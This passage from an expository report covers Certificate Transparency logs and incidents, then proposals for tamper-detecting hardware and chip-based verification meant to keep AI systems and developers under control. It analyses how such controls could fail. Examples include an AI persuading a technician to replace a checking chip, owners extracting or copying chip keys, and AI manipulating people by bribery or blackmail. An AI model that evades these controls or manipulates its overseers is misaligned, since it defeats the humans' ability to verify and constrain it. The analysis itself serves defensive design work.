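A permanent log can also conflict with the right to have personal data erased. Both proposals suggest encrypting the entries, basing the hashes on data that can remain in the log, and erasing an entry by destroying the decryption key. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the operator also has to destroy or replace the key for the whole group of entries, because it could otherwise use that key to derive the entry's key again. A verifier can then still confirm that the entry existed but can no longer read it. Bindschaedler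 and colleagues say that whether this satisfies data protection law depends on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps the data, and whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person.

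## Certificate Transparency, a public append-only log

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record who is supposed to control each website. Anyone can check whether these logs have been rewritten, just as the inspector who wrote down 846 could expose a manager who later rewrote the vaccine log, but only by coming back to compare.

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website sends it a TLS certificate, a statement signed by a certificate authority (CA) that a public key belongs to a particular domain name or internet address. The CA is supposed to check first that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers and operating systems trust many CAs, and any of them can normally issue certificates for any domain, so one careless or compromised CA can let an impostor pose as a bank. In 2011 intruders broke into the Dutch CA DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds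 of certificates. The break-in motivated the introduction of Certificate Transparency, according to *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), by the network company Cloudflare.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs to which CAs submit their certificates. Log operators cannot remove or change an entry without leaving evidence. A CA can still issue a false certificate, but the owner of a domain can search the logs and find certificates they never requested. Anyone may submit a certificate, as long as it comes from a CA that the log accepts. This condition keeps people from filling the logs with junk.

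### A Merkle tree over eight entries

Certificate logs use a Merkle tree, which allows much shorter proofs than a plain hash chain. The operator hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. For eight certificates d₁ to d₈ and a hash function H, the tree has four levels.

| Level | Hashes | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | h₁ to h₈ | h₁ = H(0, d₁), and so on |
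| Pairs | h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆, h₇₈ | h₁₂ = H(1, h₁, h₂), and so on |
| Fours | h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈ | h₁₋₄ = H(1, h₁₂, h₃₄), and so on |
| Root | R₈ | R₈ = H(1, h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈) |

The 0 and 1 distinguish entries from inner hashes. Without them, someone could present h₁ and h₂, written one after the other, as a single entry with the same hash as the real pair.

The operator regularly signs a tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries and the time. An inclusion proof shows that a given certificate is in the tree with that root. For d₆, the proof consists of h₅, h₇₈ and h₁₋₄. Without seeing the other seven certificates, the verifier computes h₆ from the certificate, combines it with h₅ to get h₅₆, combines that with h₇₈ to get h₅₋₈, and combines that with h₁₋₄. If the result equals R₈, the certificate is in the tree.

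Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A log with 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier tree head. Suppose a verifier holds the root from when the log had six entries, R₆ = H(1, h₁₋₄, h₅₆). The operator sends h₁₋₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The verifier recomputes R₆ from the first two hashes and R₈ from all three. If both match the signed roots, the first six entries are the same in both trees. An operator who had replaced d₂ would have a different h₁₋₄ in the new tree, and could not find a single value that fits both roots. For about a million entries, a consistency proof has at most 21 hashes.

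### A promise before the entry

A browser usually accepts a certificate without seeing an inclusion proof. Before issuing the certificate, the CA sends the log a precertificate, which has essentially the same contents. The log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which Laurie and colleagues call a "promise" to add the entry within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay. The CA includes this timestamp in the finished certificate, and the browser checks the log operator's signature on the timestamp.

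This arrangement avoids delays. The CA can issue the certificate before the operator has updated the tree and signed a new head, and the browser can load the page even if the log is unreachable. It also protects privacy, because a browser that requested a proof from the log would reveal which website its user was visiting. Validators that look up a camera's certificate online have a similar privacy problem.

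A false certificate can work for a period during which nobody can find it in the log. The operator has one merge delay to add the entry and may then serve a tree head that is up to one merge delay old, so this period can last twice the merge delay, or two days if the delay is 24 hours. During this time the browser relies on the log operator to keep its promise to add the entry. A CA and a log operator could collude to exploit this, so many browsers require timestamps from at least two logs. If an operator breaks its promise, the signed timestamp is evidence against it, provided that someone later asks for the inclusion proof.

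### Split views

A dishonest log operator could keep two trees, showing the impostor's victim one that contains the false certificate and the bank one that does not. Both tree heads have valid signatures, and all the proofs are correct within each tree. This is a split view, the same attack as the forks in the Agent Flight Recorder tests. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until an additional mechanism deals with the problem.

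The bank and the victim could detect the split by comparing tree heads. If both heads cover 1,000 entries but have different roots, the two signatures together prove that something is wrong with the log. If one covers 1,000 entries and the other 1,200, they can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator cannot produce. This comparison is called gossip. Laurie and colleagues describe it as an area of research and do not specify how browsers should do it. An impostor who controls the victim's connection might block the comparison. Gossip could also let an operator identify users by giving each one a slightly different tree head and recognising that tree head when it turned up again. The specification therefore limits how often a log may sign new tree heads.

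Witnesses do the comparison in advance. A witness is a separate service that remembers the last tree head it signed for each log. When the operator sends a newer tree head with a consistency proof, the witness checks the proof and adds its signature if the proof is valid. The verifier accepts a tree head only if at least N of M known witnesses have signed it.

An honest witness never signs two conflicting histories. If each history needs signatures from N of the M witnesses, at least 2N − M witnesses must have signed both, and the operator has to corrupt all of them. With 15 witnesses and a threshold of eight, one corrupt witness can be enough. A threshold of 12 raises the minimum to nine, but the log then cannot get a new tree head accepted when four witnesses are offline.

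Witnesses also become part of the trusted base. A-SIT's *The Role OF VDRs in the VC Ecosystem* points out that protection against split views may force users to rely on additional parties. The trusted base also includes the software that counts the signatures. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) describes a fault in sigstore-go, a library for verifying software signatures. A user could require confirmation from several logs, but the library did not check that the confirmations came from different logs, so a single compromised log could satisfy the requirement. A month later, OSV's *GO-2026-6180* (2026) reported a fault in the software that checks downloads for the programming language Go. Malicious servers could supply code that was not in the transparency log, and examining the log would not have revealed this.

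### How far witnessing has got in 2026

Witnesses exist, but most of the services their operators describe are still for testing. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports 15 purpose-built devices, called ArmoredWitness, held by trusted custodians around the world. TrustFabric, a team at Google, operates the network, which relies on that team's reputation alone. Fifteen signatures from these devices are therefore weaker evidence than signatures from 15 unrelated organisations, much as matching readings from three identical accelerometers are weaker evidence than matching readings from three different ones. An earlier TrustFabric network monitored logs that mainly record software and firmware, not website certificates.

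transparency.dev's list of TrustFabric witnesses includes development and staging services, while the team is still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency*, the website of a company that runs certificate logs, also lists a testing witness and a staging witness. Its production witness is "under construction" and has no launch date. Capacity does not seem to be the obstacle, since IPng Networks has tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another staging service, which its operators expect to have bugs.

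A redesign of website certificates may bring in something similar. In *Merkle Tree Certificates*, Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) propose that the CA first add the certificate's contents to its own log. Other organisations, called cosigners, then check that the log is append-only and sign its new state. The finished certificate contains an inclusion proof and these signatures, so the browser no longer depends on a promise to add the entry later. Benjamin (2025) explains in *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)* that if the CA's log splits, each mirror of the log stays with one version and shows it to monitors.

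The main reason for the redesign is that quantum-resistant signatures are much longer than the 64 bytes possible today. With one of the new methods, a CA's signature and timestamps from two logs would add 7,260 bytes to each connection. Chrome will rely on Merkle Tree Certificates for such signatures, according to *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026). The specification was still a draft in July 2026, when Chrome planned to start taking applications from cosigners for testing.

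### One flipped bit in Yeti 2022

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Andrew Ayer's monitoring service, Cert Spotter, raised an alert about Yeti 2022, a log operated by the certificate authority DigiCert. Cert Spotter had downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and calculated their root, which did not match the root DigiCert had signed (Ayer, 2021, *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*).

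Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. He calculated the entry's correct hash, flipped each bit in turn, and found that the hash matched the tree only when the lowest bit of the first byte was flipped. A different certificate would have changed about half of the 256 bits, so the single wrong bit suggested an accident, probably a hardware error or a cosmic ray. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, also found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault.

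The certificate itself was undamaged, but DigiCert could not repair the tree. It could have kept the signed root only by finding a different certificate that produced the same wrong hash, which is infeasible for the same reason that undetected tampering is. Correcting the hash would have meant signing a second root for the same number of entries, as an operator presenting a split view does. By contrast, the operator of an earlier log, Nimbus 2018, could correct the entries that the log returned so that they matched the signed tree, as Ayer explained in a message to a mailing list.

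Chrome retired Yeti 2022, effective 21 July 2021. Web users noticed nothing, because Chrome and Apple required each certificate to carry timestamps from two to five logs, depending on its lifetime, and only one of those logs had to remain in good standing. Ayer counts seven earlier log failures, none of which affected web users. More logs have failed since then. Chrome retired DigiCert's Yeti 2025 in July 2025 after it ran into unrecoverable errors (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*). IPng Networks lists one of its 2026 logs as retired because of a software bug.

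### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Millions of devices use Cloudflare's service at the address 1.1.1.1 to translate domain names into internet addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker with one of these certificates and its private key could have impersonated the service, but only to devices that trusted Fina and whose traffic the attacker could intercept. Microsoft's list of trusted CAs included Fina, but the default lists of Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not.

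Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests and that someone had entered the wrong address. It had also submitted them to the public logs. According to Cloudflare's timeline, Fina revoked five of the twelve within 35 minutes of issuing them, while others stayed valid for weeks or months. The first public report came on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate. Cloudflare misclassified two reports sent to its vulnerability programme and began investigating on 3 September, after a message to a public mailing list. That day, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed three certificates that were still valid, the oldest from 24 May. Fina had revoked all twelve by the next morning.

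Cloudflare was unusually well equipped to notice the certificates because it runs certificate logs and offers customers a monitoring service. "We failed three times," it wrote. Its monitoring system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, it had not set up enough filtering to handle the many legitimate certificates for its domains, and it had not turned on alerts for all of those domains because they would have been too noisy without filtering. The logs held correct evidence, but the checking premise failed because nobody at Cloudflare was looking at the relevant entries.

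In the discussion after Zhang's report, others pointed to a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and to several for private network addresses, which a public CA should never certify.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, though it could not verify Fina's statement that it had destroyed the private keys. It also called the discovery lucky. Browsers generally reject certificates without timestamps from a log, but most programs that use 1.1.1.1 do not, so they would have accepted Fina's certificates even if Fina had never logged them. Since then, Chrome has started requiring the CAs in its programme to log every TLS certificate, and DigiCert ended its customers' right to opt out of logging on 1 June 2026. Chrome's rule would not have applied to Fina, however, because Chrome did not trust Fina.

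### From certificates to pressure readings

The technique itself is easy to apply to other data. Laurie and colleagues describe it as a general mechanism for logging any kind of data, and Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, added a transparency log to a directory of public keys in fewer than 500 lines of code. If a log held a year of pressure readings, taken once a minute, an inclusion proof would need at most 20 hashes. The log could require a signature from a registered gauge instead of a certificate from an accepted CA.

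Witnesses could sign this log without any changes, because they check only that it is append-only and never examine its entries. The plant could therefore keep its readings confidential and still prove to an inspector that it had not rewritten them. For the same reason, witness signatures would not be evidence that the readings were true. transparency.dev gives the example of a firmware log, whose witnesses cannot tell whether the firmware is legitimate.

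A website's owner can usually recognise a false certificate for it. Cloudflare, for example, knows which certificates it has requested for 1.1.1.1, so it can find a false one by checking the log, even if the signature is valid. Nobody has a comparable list of true pressures. If the gauge records 8.2 bar when the true pressure is 11, a thousand people can download the entry and verify its inclusion proof without noticing the error. The plant operator is the person most likely to know the true pressure, but may have a reason to hide it. An independent reader needs another source, such as a second gauge that the operator does not control. In the test-ban example, the seismic stations abroad provided that source.

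The incentive to log also differs. An impostor who wants a browser to accept a false certificate normally has to put it in a public log, where the victim can find it. A plant operator who wants to hide an overpressure benefits from leaving the reading out. The regulator can reduce this problem by requiring one entry a minute and treating every gap as a violation. The operator would then have to supply a false reading, which the log would accept if the gauge had signed it.

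Delay matters more for some measurements than for certificates. With a merge delay of 24 hours, an overpressure might not appear in the public log for two days. That delay could be acceptable for an annual inspection, but the log would be useless for shutting down the plant in time.

Errors are also harder to correct in a log of pressure readings, because a CA can issue a new certificate after a log failure or a mistake, but a plant can't repeat a past measurement. If a flipped bit damaged the only log of the readings, the regulator would have to decide whether to accept the plant's explanation. Sending each signed reading to two logs run by different organisations would avoid depending on one log, just as certificates with timestamps from several logs remained usable after Yeti 2022 failed.

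## Proposals to build tamper-detecting hardware into AI safety guarantees

A public log can show that a plant has not rewritten its pressure readings, but it cannot stop the plant's owner from opening the gauge and copying the key that signs them. Sandia's treaty-monitoring devices guard against this with an enclosure that destroys the key when it detects an intrusion. Several AI safety researchers want similar enclosures for AI chips and other sensitive machines. The most ambitious proposal also calls for a mathematical proof that nobody could get past the enclosure undetected.

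### Provably compliant hardware

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) define provably compliant hardware as hardware that provably meets a formal specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key and a GPU that runs only programs carrying a proof of their own compliance. The GPU would check the proof before running the program, so nobody would have to trust the AI system that wrote the program. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this the only sure way to control AI systems more intelligent than people, since even those systems cannot do what is provably impossible.

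Tegmark and Omohundro's argument relies on trusting the hardware that checks the proofs instead of the AI system. To protect that hardware, they suggest adding sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. A formal rule would specify when the device warns other devices of an attack and when it erases its cryptographic keys (zeroisation). After the keys are erased, an intruder could not use the device to sign anything. For some sites, they also suggest systems that destroy dangerous chemicals or biological materials if someone breaks in.

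Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device. They also point out that zeroisation gives attackers a new way to cause damage, because anyone who can trigger it can disable the device.

No one has yet proved that tamper-detecting hardware would detect every possible attack. Tegmark and Omohundro list "proofs of detection of *every* physically possible attack" as a challenge problem, along with the mathematical framework for such proofs. Any physical device can be approximated as a computation, but someone would have to bound the approximation error and work out how it affects the device's behaviour. They mention Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's SGX as examples of existing secure hardware, but do not claim that either is provably compliant. The 2025 memory-bus attacks later extracted keys from SGX.

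### What a proof of tamper detection would have to cover

Suppose a chip with a secret key sits in a sealed box lined with sensors. Counting from the start of an attack, let D be the time until the sensors register it, E the time the chip needs to erase the key, and K the earliest time at which the attacker could have the key. The proof has to show that

D + E < K

for every attack it covers. If the sensors take a millisecond to respond, the erasure takes another millisecond, and a tool needs at least a second to get from the wall of the box to the chip, the margin is large. An engineer could prove the inequality for that tool and confirm it by experiment.

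Extending the proof to every physically possible attack is much harder, partly because some attacks barely disturb the box. The device used in TEE.fail only read traffic on the memory bus, and a radio receiver outside the box can pick up faint signals from the chip. The sensors might register nothing in either case, so D would have no limit. The proof would therefore also need a bound on how much information the shielding lets out of the box.

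If a harmless event, such as a fan failing on a hot day, produces the same sensor readings as an attack, no rule based on those readings can erase the key in one case and keep it in the other. A designer can choose a sensitive threshold and accept some false alarms, but must then show that every real attack crosses it.

The proof must also describe the device as manufactured, which may differ from the design. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a published attack in which a hidden capacitor on a chip charges when a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a back door. Tamper sensors would not detect this because the attack does not require opening the device. Tegmark and Omohundro propose provably protected manufacturing and a record of where the chip has been since. This extends the trusted base to the factory and the delivery route.

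Tegmark and Omohundro defend their demand for proofs with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that a safety property without a proof must have some way to fail, which a sufficiently capable AI may find. However, the theorem guarantees only that the property fails in some model of the axioms, and that model need not be the real device. For example, if the axioms leave out temperature, they allow a device that leaks its key when heated, even if the real one does not. Likewise, a proof such as VRASED's covers the real device only if the device satisfies every axiom.

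A successful proof would still be valuable because a valid signature would be evidence that nobody had extracted the key by any attack the proof covers, which supports the key-secrecy premise. If the enclosure also held the whole signing program, the proof would also support the intended-signer premise.

A tamper-detecting enclosure would help less with the pressure gauge's reading. The diaphragm has to touch the gas, so part of the sensor stays outside any sealed box, and an attacker can inject signals there. A chip that counts its own calculations doesn't need such an opening, because what it measures happens inside the box. Tamper-detecting enclosures therefore seem better suited to AI chips than to most other sensors.

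### How the guaranteed-safe framework relies on such hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI framework. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They therefore describe a hierarchy that starts with simple components such as sensors, memory devices and processors. Each component would come with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification, including a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. The proof for a larger system would build on the proofs for its components.

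They add that a specification could require sensors to detect tampering and respond by erasing private keys. This requirement is easy to write, but the specification does not show that anyone can build such a sensor.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the strictest level of world model for sensors. One level lower, the world model is a verified simplification of the laws of physics, and the specification requires the system to stay where those laws are known to be accurate. This level seems a better fit for tamper detection because engineers could state the temperatures and voltages for which the proof holds. An attacker may try to push the device outside that range, so the proof would also have to show that the device erases its key in time.

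One of the framework's examples assumes secure hardware. An AI system allocates computing power in a data centre shared by several customers, and the safety specification requires it to respect legal limits on computing and detect attempted breaches. The world model contains "cryptographically secured hardware". Suppose the limit is 1,000 chip-hours a day, but the owner has tampered with the meters so that they record half the true use. The AI system could then allocate 2,000 chip-hours while the meters recorded 1,000, and the proof would still be correct. Hardware with proven tamper detection could justify this part of the world model, but until it exists, the meters belong in the trusted base.

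### An argument that ends at a security chip

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, propose a rule enforcer that checks every command from an AI system before it reaches, for example, a car's brakes. They assume an AI with "infinite intelligence" that knows every detail of the design and seeks a catastrophe. Their guarantee rests on three stated assumptions:

- The AI system and the machine it controls run on physically separate devices.
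- The AI attacks only through software and networks. Attacks on hardware are out of scope, except those carried out through software.
- People can write rules that, if fully enforced, keep the machine from threatening society.

Their security analysis reduces each threat to another one until it reaches one of these assumptions.

| What has to hold | Why it is supposed to hold |
|---|---|
| The AI cannot bypass the rule enforcer | The operating system lets only the enforcer control the machine |
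| The operating system is intact | A trusted computing platform with a TPM checks it |
| The rule enforcer is intact | The same platform checks its signature before loading it |
| The platform is intact | It protects itself, under the second assumption |
| The signing keys stay secret | They never leave dedicated chips, under the second assumption |
| The rules are good enough | The third assumption |

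Engineers can use this reduction to decide where to concentrate physical protection. But the guarantee then covers an AI of unlimited intelligence only when it attacks through software and networks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI systems to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. An AI that cannot forge a signature might persuade a technician to replace the chip that checks it, and the second assumption excludes such an attack.

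The argument also needs assumptions that are not on the list. A signature check at loading shows that the operating system is the approved version, but that version must also be free of flaws that an attacker could exploit while it runs. The formal proof shows that each command is acceptable in the state s, which the enforcer derives from sensor readings. The proof has no separate variable for the true state, so a false speed reading can lead the enforcer to approve an unsafe command. Xiang and colleagues found the same omission in models of braking cars.

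### Verifying AI developers through their chips

Governments may agree to limit the training of powerful AI models, and each would want evidence that the others were complying. In principle, AI developers could supply some of it with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that these proofs still require far too much computation for AI and that verification needs support from the chips.

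*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines four ways the hardware could help. The report grew out of an August 2024 workshop with researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

| Mechanism | What the hardware would do | One way an owner might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Training and use reports | Measure the computation and sign the result | Falsify the meter |
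| Cluster configuration | Report or limit which chips work together | Use a few compromised chips to connect separate clusters |
| Location verification | Answer timed challenges from servers in known places | Copy a chip's key to a chip elsewhere |
| Offline licensing | Slow down or stop after a licensed amount of work | Disable the meter or the limit |

Location verification shows how physics can support a guarantee. A server sends the chip an unpredictable challenge and times the signed answer. If the answer arrives 4 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the round trip was at most 1,200 km, because nothing travels faster than light, so the key that signed the answer must have been within 600 km of the server. An owner who delays the answer only increases this maximum distance. The bound holds whatever equipment an attacker has, as long as the server's clock and recorded location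 are accurate.

The light-speed bound, however, only locates the key, so if the owner has copied the key to a second chip near the server, the first chip can be on another continent. Location estimates more precise than this bound also need assumptions about internet delays, which an owner could distort by renting a private fibre line. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a satellite navigation receiver that would stop an AI system from running outside a permitted area, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers can fake GPS signals.

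The other mechanisms depend on keys and meters in the same way, so all four need protection against someone who can open the hardware. The most detailed design for this is FlexHEG, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). It puts one or more AI chips in a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, which encrypts and authenticates the data that leave the chips. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate system wipes all secrets, including the signing key. Nobody should be able to trigger this wipe remotely, which reduces the danger that Tegmark and Omohundro saw in zeroisation, though someone next to the enclosure could still trigger it.

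The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, or just issue signed statements that the owner may show to others. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends that the processor also withstand attacks that get through the enclosure. A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), examines whether the design could support an international agreement on frontier AI.

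FlexHEG was still an idea in mid-2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025) describes the devices as "conceptual hardware modules". In *flexHEG*, a February 2025 talk, Dalrymple divided the feasibility question into six smaller problems and said that not all of them had complete solutions.

### When the owner is the attacker

Chip security has mostly protected users against outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues point out that verification reverses this, because the users themselves may be the attackers. They adopt a division into three situations:

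- The owner spends little on attacks and strongly wants to avoid discovery.
- The owner spends heavily but still wants to avoid discovery.
- The owner spends heavily and does not care about discovery.

Evidence of tampering can deter an owner only if the owner fears discovery and an inspector looks for the evidence. Zeroisation, which erases the chip's signing key, would still prevent an owner who does not fear discovery from signing false reports, but the chip may keep computing without the key. The FlexHEG design therefore includes an option to disable the chip permanently, for example by blowing many tiny fuses on it.

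An owner also has more opportunities to attack the hardware than a burglar does. According to the abstract of a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, an adversary with enough time can copy a chip's design and extract its secrets.

The owner can also practise on spare chips. If the enclosure erased the key in 99% of attacks and each chip cost $30,000, the owner would need about 100 attempts per extracted key, at a cost of $3 million. O'Gara and colleagues put the spending of each leading AI developer at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so this would be affordable.

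How much damage a stolen key can do depends on the mechanism. If every chip has its own key, a stolen key lets the owner impersonate only one chip, and hiding a large training run would require thousands of keys. A limit on cluster size is easier to defeat because a few compromised chips could pass results between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

False alarms could hide the 99 wiped chips, which should otherwise look suspicious. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 has one false alarm every ten years, the cluster has about 10,000 a year, or about 27 a day. If the alarms are independent, the yearly total normally varies by about 100, so 99 extra ones would not stand out. A regulator could inspect every wiped chip for damage, but would have to do about 27 inspections a day.

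Existing enclosures may not suit AI chips. According to O'Gara and colleagues, much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs an enclosure that lets heat out without letting an attacker in. Tamper sensors also need power, including during shipping. One alternative derives a cryptographic key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure, so that damage changes the key even when the power is off. O'Gara and colleagues call for tests of such methods on AI hardware. Their aim for formal verification is much more modest than that of Tegmark and Omohundro. They recommend it for the most critical components but think that proofs for every component in all relevant circumstances are probably infeasible.

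The owner also has reasons for distrust. In the talk, Dalrymple requires a FlexHEG device to be trustworthy to its owner and rules out covert surveillance channels. Signed reports from AI chips could carry hidden messages, as Simmons's seismic records could, so the owner would need some control over how the guarantee processor produces its signatures.

### Security levels and seals

Commercial hardware security modules, which are protected devices for storing keys, already use zeroisation. FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, sets four levels of physical security. Level 1 requires little more than production-grade parts. Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering, for example on a seal or coating. At Level 3, opening a cover or door must trigger zeroisation. Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction, as well as protection against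 abnormal temperatures and voltages.

Level 4 comes closest to what Tegmark and Omohundro want, but a certificate shows that a module met a fixed set of requirements, not that it would detect every attack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a similar certification process for the guarantee processor. O'Gara and colleagues propose adding requirements for high-performance chips and side channels to Levels 3 and 4.

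Simple seals provide weaker evidence. Roger Johnston's group at Los Alamos National Laboratory assessed a large number of commercial and government seals and found that practised attackers could quickly defeat many of them with cheap, widely available tools. Defeating a seal means opening it and then restoring or replacing it so that the usual inspection finds nothing wrong. These results are relevant to proposals that rely on an inspector noticing a broken seal, including the radio tags of the Proof of Cloud Alliance. They do not apply directly to enclosures that erase a key, because an attacker cannot restore an erased key.

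### Dickson's critique and the replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 critique by Andrew Dickson, questions whether strong proofs about the physical world are possible. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules that a theorem prover could use. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data on starting conditions, which Dickson considers very difficult to obtain. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades.

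In an online reply, one supporter of formal methods agreed with most of Dickson's points but not with his conclusions. The supporter expected that over the next decade, much more powerful adversaries would make proofs more necessary, and AI systems with much better mathematical abilities would make proofs easier to produce. Another reply described current practice in chip design, where engineers prove smaller parts correct and test larger designs with random inputs. It cited a 2023 proof that a division circuit was correct, which took a computer 7.5 hours.

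Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a related objection, that the world is too complex to model accurately. They argue that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write the premises down, but writing them down does not make them true.

Dickson's objection seems weaker for a sealed box than for a city street, because engineers design the box and can control much of what is inside it. It is stronger for the attacker's tools, which nobody can list in advance. Better theorem provers would help derive conclusions from axioms about the box, such as how quickly its sensors respond. Someone would still have to measure finished boxes to check whether the axioms hold, and a regulator would receive those measurements as records.
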